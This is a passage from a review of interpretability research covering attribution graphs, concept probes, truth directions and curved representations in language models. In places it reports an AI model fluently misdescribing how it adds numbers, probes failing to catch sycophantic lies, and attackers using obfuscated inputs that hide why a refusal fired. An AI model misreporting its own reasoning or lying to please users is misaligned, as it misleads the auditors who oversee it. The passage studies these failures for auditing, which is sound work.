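Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is guaranteed. Ameisen and colleagues freeze attention and fix the MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers. Within that range, a direct edge in the graph almost has to show up in the experiment, since both come from the same weights. The experiment mainly tests whether the effect carries on to later features and to the output, as it did with "Sacramento".

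The intervention strengths are another weakness. Setting a group of features to zero often changes the output too little, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because their features capture only part of each mechanism. Researchers therefore set the features to negative values, which may create activations that no text would produce. Ameisen and colleagues also usually tried several layer ranges and reported the one with the largest effect.

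Their broader tests are more informative. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph assigned, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same small changes in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the two sets of effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew quickly over further layers. Graphs therefore seem fairly reliable about which features affect which over a few layers, but a long chain of steps needs its own experiment.

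### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues also traced how Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". The graph has parallel paths. One uses the rough sizes of the numbers to estimate a sum near 92. Another uses only the last digits, with a feature that detects a 6 plus a 9 and promotes answers ending in 5, which combines with the estimate to give 95.

Inhibiting the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the rough estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Inhibiting those for the final 9 gave 91. The exact wrong answers don't mean much. The 98 looks as if the model had added 9 to itself in the last column, but adding 6 to itself in the second case would have given 92, not 91.

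When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add the last digits, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The graph shows no such procedure. The mismatch doesn't have to involve any intent to mislead. Haiku learned to add by predicting answers and learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and nothing in training forces the two to match. An auditor who asked the model how it adds would get a fluent but wrong description.

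### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues judge that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter.

Attention causes many of the failures. The graphs show what information moved between positions but not why the model attended to those positions. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Haiku's next word contains edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output. It doesn't show that the model attends to "Sally" because it followed the earlier "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph shows that Haiku answered "B" because of a feature active on option B, but not how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found three features by hand that seem to mark correct answers,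 but they could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

Attention can in principle be traced too. The score that a head gives to a pair of positions is a product of a query and a key, so it breaks down into one term for each pair of features:

$$q \cdot k = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\,b_j\,m_{ij},$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the feature strengths at the two positions and $m_{ij}$ is a fixed number for that head. With 235 active features at each position, this gives 55,225 terms for a single head and a single pair of positions. The relevant behaviour may also be spread over several heads. Another approach is to train models that use fewer attention links to begin with. Barez and colleagues include this attention-sparse training among the methods that make a model easier to interpret by design.

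Error nodes can hide what an auditor is looking for. In one test, Haiku refused a request, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, for a password-searching macro. Almost all the nodes on the request were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. Attackers use odd inputs like this one, and transcoders reconstruct them badly.

The graphs also show only active features, even though a feature's inactivity can explain an output. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invented an answer, a researcher has to know why the declining features were inactive. Comparing prompts about Michael Jordan and the made-up "Michael Batkin" revealed these features, but the method requires the researcher to already suspect what to compare.

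### Use on open models

Training a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate roughly 210 hours on an H100, a type of AI chip, for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion version. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that produces the graphs for popular open models, so other groups can start from existing transcoders.

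Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode have since published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, though Anthropic's involvement means this isn't a fully independent check. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) list only a few other applications of cross-layer transcoders, including studies of how a model compares numbers, of multilingual models and of attention. Researchers outside Anthropic can clearly run the method, but whether the graphs are as accurate on other models has been tested much less.

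### Tracing a concept instead of a word

Palit and colleagues used the open tools for a different purpose. An ordinary attribution graph explains the model's next token, but the model may represent something that isn't apparent from that token. For example, a model reading a harassment report that quotes an insult might continue with "removed", and a graph for "removed" might not show how the model recognised the insult.

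Palit and colleagues' method, Concept-Targeted Attribution, keeps the graph but uses it to explain a probe's score, $S = \theta^\top x_\ell$, where $x_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and $\theta$ is the concept's direction. They trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, two small models from 2024. For each concept, they used the layer where the average score rises most steeply.

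For each of 50 prompts per concept, they built a concept graph for the probe score and a next-token graph for the next token. They then removed the features found only in the concept graph, only in the next-token graph, or in both. The table gives the results for Gemma, with each cell showing the probe score after removal and the share of prompts on which the most likely next token changed.

| Concept and normal score | Removed from concept graph only | Removed from next-token graph only | Removed from both |
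|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, 102.5 | 41.3; 0% | 101.8; 100% | 36.5; 38% |
| Sentiment, 28.3 | −12.1; 0% | 28.7; 100% | 0.6; 30% |
| Reasoning, −21.4 | −16.4; 0% | −20.9; 92% | −11.2; 17% |
| Truthfulness, 41.9 | 29.8; 25% | 41.8; 100% | 2.9; 67% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that encoding a concept and producing the next token use separable circuits. The first two columns fit this conclusion well for toxicity and sentiment. Removing about 190 features cut the toxicity score by more than half without changing any next token.

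The circuits partly overlap, so the claim that they don't is too strong. Between 46% and 60% of the features in Gemma's concept graphs, depending on the concept, also appear in the next-token graphs. For three of the four concepts, removing these shared features changed the score more than removing those found only in the concept graphs. For truthfulness, the shared features accounted for most of the score.

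The way the groups were chosen also favours a clean result. A feature belongs to the concept graph only if pruning dropped it from the next-token graph, so it had little estimated influence on the next token. Removing it leaves the token unchanged, which confirms the estimate but is weaker evidence of how the model is organised. A feature in a layer after the probe's also can't affect the probe's score, so some of the near-zero changes in the middle column may be automatic.

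Another problem is that the next token often has little to do with the concept. Many of the truthfulness prompts are complete statements, such as "The capital of Japan is Osaka." The token after the full stop probably doesn't depend on whether the statement is true. A more demanding test would use behaviour that should depend on the concept, such as whether the model agrees with the statement when asked.

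The results for Llama add only limited support. As in Gemma, removing next-token features changed the token on every prompt and barely moved the probe scores. But the truthfulness probe was right only 55.2% of the time, close to chance, and removing the 11 or so features specific to its graph had no measurable effect. The sentiment probe reached 63.0%, and removing its features moved the score from −0.47 to +2.40, far past zero, which doesn't look like the simple loss of a concept. Toxicity gave the clearest result, with a probe accuracy of 90.9%, and reasoning gave a weaker one. The evidence that features can affect a concept's score without affecting the next token is therefore reasonable for toxicity in two small models but weak for truthfulness, which matters most to someone checking for deception.

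Palit and colleagues also found that the shape of a concept graph predicts how accurate the probe is at that layer. The rank correlation was 0.91 in Gemma and 0.81 in Llama. When they subtracted each concept's average accuracy, the Llama correlation fell to 0.34, with a confidence interval that included zero. Most of the original Llama correlation may therefore arise because some concepts are easier for the probe to read than others.

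The graphs are more useful for showing what a probe responds to. Palit and colleagues wanted the toxicity probe to detect harmful intent rather than particular words, so they trained it on toxic sentences paired with polite versions of the same content. Yet two features in the model's first layer explain much of its score, one active on insults about people's intelligence and the other on swear words and slurs. The training pairs may be the reason, since rewriting a sentence politely removes exactly those words. In the truthfulness graphs, one of the most informative features responds to place names, and much of the training data is statements about cities. Both probes were about 90% accurate, and the accuracy alone would not have revealed either problem.

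## Finding the direction that represents a concept

Like Palit and colleagues' toxicity probe, any concept vector depends on the examples used to find it and the method that turns them into a vector. Much of the work on choosing good examples and methods has concerned truth. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) asked whether Meta's LLaMA-2 models represent the truth of a factual statement as a direction in the residual stream.

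### From examples to a vector

The first step is to collect examples that differ in the concept. Marks and Tegmark filled simple templates to get true statements, such as "The city of Toronto is in Canada", and false ones, such as the same sentence about Chicago. To decide where to read the activations, they asked the model to label statements TRUE or FALSE and patched activations from the Toronto prompt into the Chicago prompt. The label depended on activations at the city's name, at the end of the statement and at the end of the prompt. Activations at the city's name probably represent the city, and those at the end of the prompt probably represent the answer, so they used those at the end of the statement. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they read layer 15 at the statement's full stop.

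The simplest vector is the difference of means,

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-,$$

where $\mu^+$ is the average activation of the true statements and $\mu^-$ that of the false ones. The main alternative is to train a probe, usually by logistic regression, which adjusts a vector $w$ and a number $b$ until $w^\top h + b$ is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. The researcher then tests the vector on new kinds of examples, and finally changes activations along it to see whether the model's behaviour follows.

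The two methods can give different directions even on perfect data. Suppose truth adds (1, 0) to an activation, falsehood adds (−1, 0), and an unrelated property such as formality adds (3, 3) or (−3, −3).

| Statement | Activation | Product with (1, 0) | Product with (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| true, formal | (4, 3) | 4 | 1 |
| true, informal | (−2, −3) | −2 | 1 |
| false, formal | (2, 3) | 2 | −1 |
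| false, informal | (−4, −3) | −4 | −1 |

The difference of means is (2, 0), the direction in which truth moves activations. Projecting onto it classifies truth badly because formality also changes the first coordinate. Projecting onto (1, −1) classifies truth perfectly because formality changes both coordinates equally and cancels out, but adding (1, −1) to an activation would also change the second coordinate, which truth does not affect.

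The difference of means is therefore usually the better choice for steering. Marks and Tegmark found that it generalised about as well as other probes and had more effect on the model's outputs. A trained probe can be better for reading a concept. A third option, linear discriminant analysis, multiplies the difference of means by $\Sigma^{-1}$, the inverse of the covariance matrix within each class. If every coordinate in the example also has random noise with a variance of 1, the result is (1.05, −0.95), close to the best probe. Linear discriminant analysis works well when the new data have the same mix of properties as the old, but it needs many examples to estimate the covariance matrix, which has about 34 million distinct entries in a space of 8,192 dimensions.

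In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish a feature's representation vector, which is added to the activation, from its probe vector, which is used to read the feature from the activation. Reading a feature accurately requires its probe vector to be nearly perpendicular to the representation vectors of other features. A feature's own two vectors can also be almost perpendicular to each other, as in a case Garg and colleagues construct.

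### Confounded examples

True statements about cities tend to contain words that often occur together, such as "Paris" and "France". The log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to a statement in Marks and Tegmark's city dataset had a correlation of 0.85 with whether the statement was true. A vector computed from these statements could therefore represent how often words occur together instead of truth.

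Inserting "not" separates truth from association. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, and across the negated statements the correlation between truth and association was −0.63. In a simplified example, truth adds (1, 0) to an activation and falsehood adds (−1, 0), while words that belong together add (0, 1) and words that don't add (0, −1). Subtracting the mean activation for false statements from the mean for true ones gives (2, 2) for plain statements and (2, −2) for negated ones. Averaging these differences gives (2, 0), which keeps the truth component and removes association.

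In this example the two differences are perpendicular. They would point in nearly opposite directions if association were the stronger property, and in nearly the same direction if truth were. Marks and Tegmark saw all three patterns in the 13-billion-parameter model, where the differences went from opposite in early layers to aligned in later ones.

The same problem affects probes that look excellent on their own data. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports this for probes trained on plain statements and evaluated by AUROC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on plain statements. On negated statements, their AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was about 0, so they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones, a fault that testing on held-out plain statements would not have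 shown. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both kinds of statement.

Sood (2025), in *One Concept at a Time*, proposes checks for whether a model has a clean subspace for a concept. The researcher writes pairs of texts that differ only in the concept and computes the difference in activations for each pair. A few directions should explain most of these differences, and two random halves of the pairs should give similar directions. Movement along these directions should track people's ratings of the concept, not text length, sentiment or topic. If the checks fail, the researcher concludes that the model has no clean subspace for the concept, a result that a difference of means alone can never give.

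### Steering and erasing

Steering replaces an activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the concept vector and $\alpha$ is the strength. Marks and Tegmark made LLaMA-2 treat false statements as true and true ones as false by changing its activations along a truth direction. Strengths are hard to compare between papers because only some researchers rescale $v$ to a standard length.

Erasure removes the concept instead. For a vector $u$ of length one, the basic form is

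$$h' = h - (u^\top h)\,u.$$

In the formality example, erasing (1, 0) leaves only the second coordinate, which takes the same values for true and false statements. Erasing the probe vector (1, −1) leaves the direction (1, 1), along which the true statements score 7 and −5 and the false ones 5 and −7, so a new probe could still classify three of the four groups correctly. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) addresses this by repeatedly training a new probe and erasing its direction. LEACE makes the class means equal with the smallest average change to the activations, which stops linear classifiers trained in the usual ways from doing better than a constant guess. After either method, a nonlinear classifier or the rest of the network may still be able to recover the concept.

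Researchers have also reported that a single direction largely controls whether some chat models refuse requests. It is less clear how well one vector can represent a change in general. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) measured how the activations of about 1,000 words moved when they replaced a neutral prompt with each of five others, such as one about the feelings the word evokes. They conclude that no single vector captures the movement. However, by their figures, the individual movements typically differed from the average direction by 38 to 50 degrees, while unrelated directions would differ by about 90. The average is therefore a reasonable first approximation, although some of the agreement may come from the prompts' shared wording. The deviations from the average follow a pattern, with movements more consistent for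 concrete words than for abstract ones.

### Three versions of one hypothesis

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that researchers use the term "linear representation" for three different claims:

- The vectors for "king" and "queen", "man" and "woman", and similar pairs all differ in the same direction.
- A linear probe can read the concept from an activation.
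- Adding a vector changes the concept in the output without changing other concepts.

To connect them, Park and colleagues look at the last layer. Let $\lambda$ be the final activation and $\gamma(y)$ the vector that the last matrix holds for token $y$, so that the token's logit is $\lambda^\top \gamma(y)$. Then

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = \lambda^\top\bigl(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\bigr).$$

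If all such pairs differ along one direction $\gamma_W$, where $W$ is the concept of gender, the right-hand side is a positive number times $\lambda^\top \gamma_W$. In that case, the word-pair direction is also a probe, which links the first claim to the second.

Steering requires another vector, $\lambda_W$. Adding it to $\lambda$ changes the log ratio for gender in proportion to $\lambda_W^\top \gamma_W$ and the log ratio for another concept $Z$ in proportion to $\lambda_W^\top \gamma_Z$. The first product must be positive, and the second must be zero for every concept $Z$ that can vary independently of gender. Park and colleagues call two concepts that can vary independently causally separable. Gender and the choice between English and French are causally separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not,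 because a word can't be changed in both ways at once.

### The causal inner product

The ordinary dot product has no special status as a way to measure angles between token vectors. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing every token vector $\gamma$ with $A\gamma$ and every activation $\lambda$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda$ leaves all the logits unchanged but can change those angles. The training objective depends only on the logits, so it doesn't determine the angles.

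Park and colleagues look for an inner product $x^\top M y$ under which the vectors for causally separable concepts $W$ and $Z$ are perpendicular, meaning $\gamma_W^\top M \gamma_Z = 0$. Setting $\lambda_W = M\gamma_W$ then gives a steering vector for $W$, because $\lambda_W^\top \gamma_Z$ is zero as required.

To find $M$, they assume that knowing one concept of a randomly chosen token reveals little about a separable one. Learning that a word is French, for example, hardly helps in guessing whether it refers to a man or a woman. So $\lambda_W^\top \gamma$ and $\lambda_Z^\top \gamma$ should be uncorrelated across the vocabulary. With $\text{Cov}$ as the covariance matrix of the token vectors, this means

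$$0 = \lambda_W^\top\,\text{Cov}\,\lambda_Z = \gamma_W^\top M\,\text{Cov}\,M\,\gamma_Z.$$

This is the same condition as $\gamma_W^\top M \gamma_Z = 0$ if $M\,\text{Cov}\,M = M$, and therefore if $M = \text{Cov}^{-1}$. The causal inner product of $x$ and $y$ is then

$$\langle x, y\rangle_C = x^\top\,\text{Cov}^{-1}\,y.$$

Other choices of $M$ also satisfy the requirements, because the assumptions leave one free number per dimension. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these numbers.

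Whether two concepts are "unrelated" depends on the chosen geometry. Suppose the covariance matrix is $\text{diag}(4, 1)$, so the token vectors vary more along the first coordinate, and two concepts have the directions (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their ordinary product is $4 - 1 = 3$, which makes them look related, but their causal product is $4/4 - 1 = 0$, so they are unrelated in the causal geometry.

The choice also affects steering. Adding (2, 1) to an activation changes the first concept's score by 5 and the second's by 3. Adding the causal steering vector, $\text{Cov}^{-1}(2, 1) = (0.5, 1)$, instead changes the first score by 2 and leaves the second unchanged.

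Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, including verb forms, gender and pairs of languages. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the differences within word pairs lined up with the concept's direction much better than the differences between random words did. A French-to-Spanish direction taken from word pairs separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text, but the gender direction didn't. The model completed "Long live the" with "king". Adding enough of the gender vector made "queen" the top prediction and pushed "king" out of the top five, without changing the log ratio between "King" and "king".

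These results support the unification at the last layer, where the activation directly determines the logits. The proofs don't cover earlier layers, where researchers usually read concepts and steer the model.

### Categories and hierarchies

Gender, as Park and colleagues define it, has two values, but many concepts have more. In later work, Park and other colleagues extended the theory to categories such as mammal, bird and fish. Their vectors are the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. The theory also covers hierarchies, where the step from a broad concept to a narrower one is perpendicular to the broad concept:

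$$(v_{\text{mammal}} - v_{\text{animal}}) \cdot v_{\text{animal}} = 0.$$

For example, animal could be (1, 0, 0), with mammal at (1, 1, 0), bird at (1, −0.5, 0.87) and fish at (1, −0.5, −0.87). The last three points form a triangle in a plane perpendicular to the animal direction. Moving from mammal to bird leaves the first coordinate at 1, so the model can change the kind of animal without making the text less about animals.

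The evidence comes from the last layer of models such as LLaMA-3 8B, where the step from a broader concept's vector to a narrower one's had a cosine close to zero with the broader concept's vector. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) summarise the objections in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Random vectors in a large space are nearly perpendicular anyway, and rescaling by the inverse covariance can make them more so. The comparison with random parent concepts is also weak. If $v_{\text{random}}$ replaces $v_{\text{animal}}$, the inner product is about $-\|v_{\text{random}}\|^2$, which can't be zero, so the real hierarchy is bound to look special by comparison.

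Averaging alone can produce the hierarchy result. Suppose 20 animal words, five of them mammals, have mutually perpendicular vectors of length one, and each category's vector is the average of its words' vectors. Then $v_{\text{animal}} \cdot v_{\text{animal}}$ and $v_{\text{mammal}} \cdot v_{\text{animal}}$ are both 1/20, so $v_{\text{mammal}} - v_{\text{animal}}$ is exactly perpendicular to $v_{\text{animal}}$, even though the words' vectors have no meaningful arrangement. Similarly, any three points that don't lie on one line form a triangle. This doesn't refute the published work, which used a more elaborate estimator, but a convincing test would have to show that real categories produce these results and made-up ones don't.

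Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, criticises the approach for treating a category only as a set of members. Xiong instead defines a category by its attributes. Each attribute, such as having feathers or laying eggs, has a direction and a threshold, and birds are the points beyond all the relevant thresholds. Adding an attribute narrows the category, so the narrower category lies inside the broader one by definition. Xiong reports evidence for this account in five groups of words, from animals to events. But GPT-4o generated both the attributes and the labels used as ground truth, so the test partly compares one language model with another.

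### Truth directions in newer models

Marks and Tegmark concluded that large enough models represent truth linearly. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the direction from false to true for "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements, while in the 70-billion-parameter model both kinds of statement had the same direction.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of cases in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the others. They largely failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer for the one the user prefers. They also failed when the user had asked the model to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement counted as a lie. These failures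 seriously limit deception probes trained on plain facts.

A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them, which Ying and colleagues take as proof that a general truth direction exists alongside more specific ones. That conclusion seems too strong. Suppose truth changes only the first coordinate in one domain and only the second in another. A probe with weights (1, 1) works in both, even though the two domains share no representation of truth.

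Their steering results are consistent with this doubt. Moving activations along domain-specific directions made the model favour correct answers more strongly, while moving them along the general direction slightly weakened that preference. The evidence for domain-specific directions is better. After Ying and colleagues erased four general directions, probes trained on one domain could still distinguish true statements from false ones in that domain, but did little better than chance in other domains.

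They also found that the ordinary cosine between two probes predicts poorly how well one works on the other's data ($R^2 = 0.56$). A version weighted by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data predicts it almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.98$):

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

This quantity equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe B is nearly perfect on that data, any probe whose scores agree with B's must also do well, so the 0.98 is less surprising than it looks. It still shows that two probes with a low ordinary cosine similarity can measure the same thing.

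Training can also change the geometry. Probes for ordinary truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base Llama-70B model, but only 0.62 in the chat model trained from it. A truth probe may therefore need retesting after any further training.

### Whether the hypothesis can be tested

Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They argue that most of these papers rely on a weak version of the hypothesis that nothing could refute. In this version, networks represent some features as directions, so a defender can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of those features. In the strong version, networks represent all features as directions, which known counterexamples, such as circular representations of weekdays, contradict.

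Their remedy is to fix the model, the location in it, the feature and the dataset before testing. The feature counts as linearly represented if some $W$ and $b$ keep the average error within a stated tolerance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\bigl[\ell(W h(x) + b,\; y(x))\bigr] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\ell$ measures the error, $h(x)$ is the activation and $y(x)$ is the feature's true value on input $x$ from dataset $D$. Whether the model uses the representation is a separate claim, which needs an intervention.

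Each of these choices can change the result. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. A failed probe may therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong feature. The choice of layer matters too. The proofs concern the last layer, but probing and steering usually work best in the middle layers, and nobody has fully explained this difference.

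Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a claim also has to state which changes of coordinates leave the representation the same. These changes form a group, and the way they transform each object is the group's action. Different groups give different hypotheses. If only rotations count, lengths and angles are meaningful. They no longer are if any invertible linear change counts, but it still makes sense to ask whether one vector lies in the span of others.

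Steering vectors and probes change differently when activations are rescaled. If the first coordinate of every activation doubles, a steering vector (1, 0) becomes (2, 0), while a probe (1, −1) must become (0.5, −1) to give the same readings. The cosine similarity between them drops from 0.71 to 0.45.

The network's design sometimes forces the choice. An attention head depends only on products $q \cdot k$, so doubling a coordinate in every query and halving it in every key doesn't change the model's output. But it can change the cosine between two keys, so that cosine isn't a property of the model's behaviour. Yao and colleagues show that this rescaling doesn't affect angles in the residual stream. They accept that a researcher may study the angles in one trained network, but a claim beyond that network would need evidence from several training runs. This seems more practical than requiring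 every paper to specify a group, as long as each paper states which inner product it uses.

Garg and colleagues distinguish the claim that activations are sums of feature vectors from the claim that linear probes can recover those features. They ask how many dimensions $d$ a layer needs to store $m$ features when at most $k$ are active at once. If any method can be used to recover the features, on the order of $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough. With linear probes and a fixed tolerance for error, on the order of $k^2\log m$ are enough, and at least about $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log(m/k)$ are necessary.

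The $k^2$ comes from interference. The total error from $k$ active features stays below $\varepsilon$ if every pair of feature vectors has a cosine below $\varepsilon/k$. Random vectors achieve this once $d$ exceeds about $4k^2\ln(m)/\varepsilon^2$. For a million features and an error of up to 0.5, that is about 22,000 dimensions with 10 features active and about 88,000 with 20.

For a fixed $k$, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, which supports the superposition hypothesis in principle. But the formula gives 12 million dimensions for the 235 features active per token in Haiku's transcoder. This doesn't rule out linear storage in Haiku, because the guarantee covers every possible combination of features, including those whose interference adds up in the same direction, which real text may rarely contain. A failed linear probe doesn't rule out linear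 storage either, since the feature may still be one term in the sum that makes up the activation.

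## Testing whether a concept's geometry is curved

The days of the week don't fit along a single direction, because Sunday comes just before Monday. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that language models arrange the days in order around a circle, and the months too. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues describe how Engels and colleagues then replaced the model's own representation of the day with a point on the circle. Much later work on curved concepts builds on these results.

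### The weekday circle

Suppose the seven days lie at equal steps of about 51 degrees on a circle with a radius of 1. Along Monday's direction, Tuesday and Sunday both have the reading 0.62, so no probe that uses this direction alone can tell them apart. Any other single direction also confuses some points on the circle. Straight-line distances are misleading too, because they grow more slowly than the number of days:

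| From Monday to | Straight-line distance | Distance along the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Wednesday | 1.56 | 1.80 |
| Thursday | 1.95 | 2.69 |

Steering from Monday to Thursday in a straight line cuts through the inside of the circle. The two days are 154 degrees apart, so the line's midpoint is $\cos(77°) = 0.22$ of the radius from the centre. The midpoint of the arc between them is at the full radius, halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday.

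Suppose the logit for each day is five times the activation's component along that day's direction. At the midpoint along the circle, Tuesday and Wednesday get 48% each. At the straight midpoint, they get only 29% each, Monday and Thursday get 14% each, and the other three days share the rest. When the activation is at Monday itself, Monday gets 76%, so no ordinary question about weekdays would produce the flat distribution at the straight midpoint.

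A researcher can start by averaging the activations for each value of the concept and plotting the averages, usually in the first two or three dimensions from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the points vary most. If the plot suggests a curve, the researcher then checks whether distances along it match differences in the concept or in the model's behaviour better than straight-line distances do. Finally, the researcher moves activations along the curve and along a straight line, and compares the resulting outputs with the model's normal outputs.

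The distance check is weak by itself. Even on the ideal circle, the two columns of the table have a correlation of 0.99, because both distances grow with the number of days. So a high correlation for straight-line distances doesn't show that a concept lies on a straight line.

### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) traces how Haiku uses curves to decide when to start a new line. (A manifold is a smooth curve or surface.) The model receives only tokens, but in text with a fixed line width it has to count the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines and check whether the next word fits. One prompt has lines of up to 50 characters and ends with "atomic number 13, also called". The current line is 42 characters long and " aluminum." needs ten more, so the word doesn't fit, and Haiku predicts a new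 line with probability 0.79.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations after layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve that resembles a helix, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variance among them. Ten learned features cover overlapping stretches of the curve, which get wider at higher counts. One feature, for example, is active from about 35 to 55 characters.

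An ordinary probe would not have revealed the curve. Linear regression on activations after layer 1 predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. If the counts are spread evenly, the typical error is about five characters, no worse than the error Gurnee and colleagues got from 150 separate probes, one for each count. They had begun with linear probes and patching but made little progress. The overlapping features led them to look for a curve.

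**The comparison with the line width.** The model represents line widths on a similar curve, and certain attention heads compare the two. As a simplified example, put a count of $i$ characters at an angle of $2i$ degrees on a circle and a width of $k$ characters at $2k$ degrees. If the head's weights turn the count by a further $2\varepsilon$ degrees, the product of query and key is

$$q \cdot k = \cos\bigl(2(k - i - \varepsilon)°\bigr).$$

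The product is highest when $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the line width. With $\varepsilon = 5$, it is 1 when 5 characters remain and 0.64 when 30 remain. If the model represented both numbers along a single direction, the product would be proportional to $i \times k$, which keeps growing and has no peak near the end of the line.

Gurnee and colleagues found this rotation by passing the probe vectors for counts and widths through a head's query and key weights. One such head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model uses several heads with different offsets. Each head's output lies almost on a line, but the outputs sum to a two-dimensional curve that separates all the values.

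About 90% of the way through the model, the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next token lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. If each is plotted on its own axis, a diagonal line separates the cases where the token fits from those where it doesn't. A flat boundary like this, fitted to averages, predicted line breaks in real text with an AUROC of 0.91. Some of the errors arose because Haiku predicted a different token from the one that followed.

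**The interventions.** Setting the six-dimensional count subspace to zero in one early layer greatly increased the prediction error only where the next token was a new line. Gurnee and colleagues also changed the count that the model perceived. In three early layers, they replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for another count $c$:

$$h' = h - \mu_{\text{true}} + \mu_c.$$

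Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. Similar experiments also worked for the two-dimensional subspace that represents the number of characters remaining.

These experiments show that the model uses the subspaces, but not that it depends on the curve. Replacing one count's average with another's would work even if the 150 averages were not arranged smoothly. The rotation is better evidence for the curve, because a single set of weights lines up counts and widths across the whole range.

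The explanation also led to a successful prediction. The counting heads sometimes attend to "@@", a marker in records of code changes, where it can make sense to start counting from it. Inserting "@@" in ordinary prose without changing the length of the line diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of the new line. Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 two-character strings. Most had only a moderate effect, and most of the few that were very disruptive looked like code or delimiters.

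How the model computes the count also matters for attribution, because studying any one head alone would miss the curve. Each important head in the first layer writes almost along a straight line, and the curve appears only when their outputs are added. Five of these heads together predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how Haiku combines several earlier lines of text into one estimate of the width, or how it handles words of several tokens.

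### Evidence from open models

To help others repeat the work, Gurnee and colleagues published attribution graphs for a line-breaking prompt on two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B. A graph can show that features for line length contribute to the prediction of a new line, which is how the Haiku study began, but it doesn't show a curve or a rotation. A full reproduction would also have to average activations by character count, find attention heads that match counts to line widths at an offset, and swap one count for another.

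Other evidence makes it plausible that the findings apply beyond Haiku. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work in which predicting line breaks in fixed-width text was one of the 400 main skills of a Pythia model with only 70 million parameters. They also cite similarly shaped curves for colours, dates and years, and for the vectors GPT-2 uses to represent a token's position.

But similar shapes are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues built artificial vectors, each similar only to its neighbours, and compressed them into five dimensions. This alone produced a rippled curve like Haiku's. A rippled curve may therefore show little more than that a model has fitted many ordered values into a few dimensions.

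### Manifold steering

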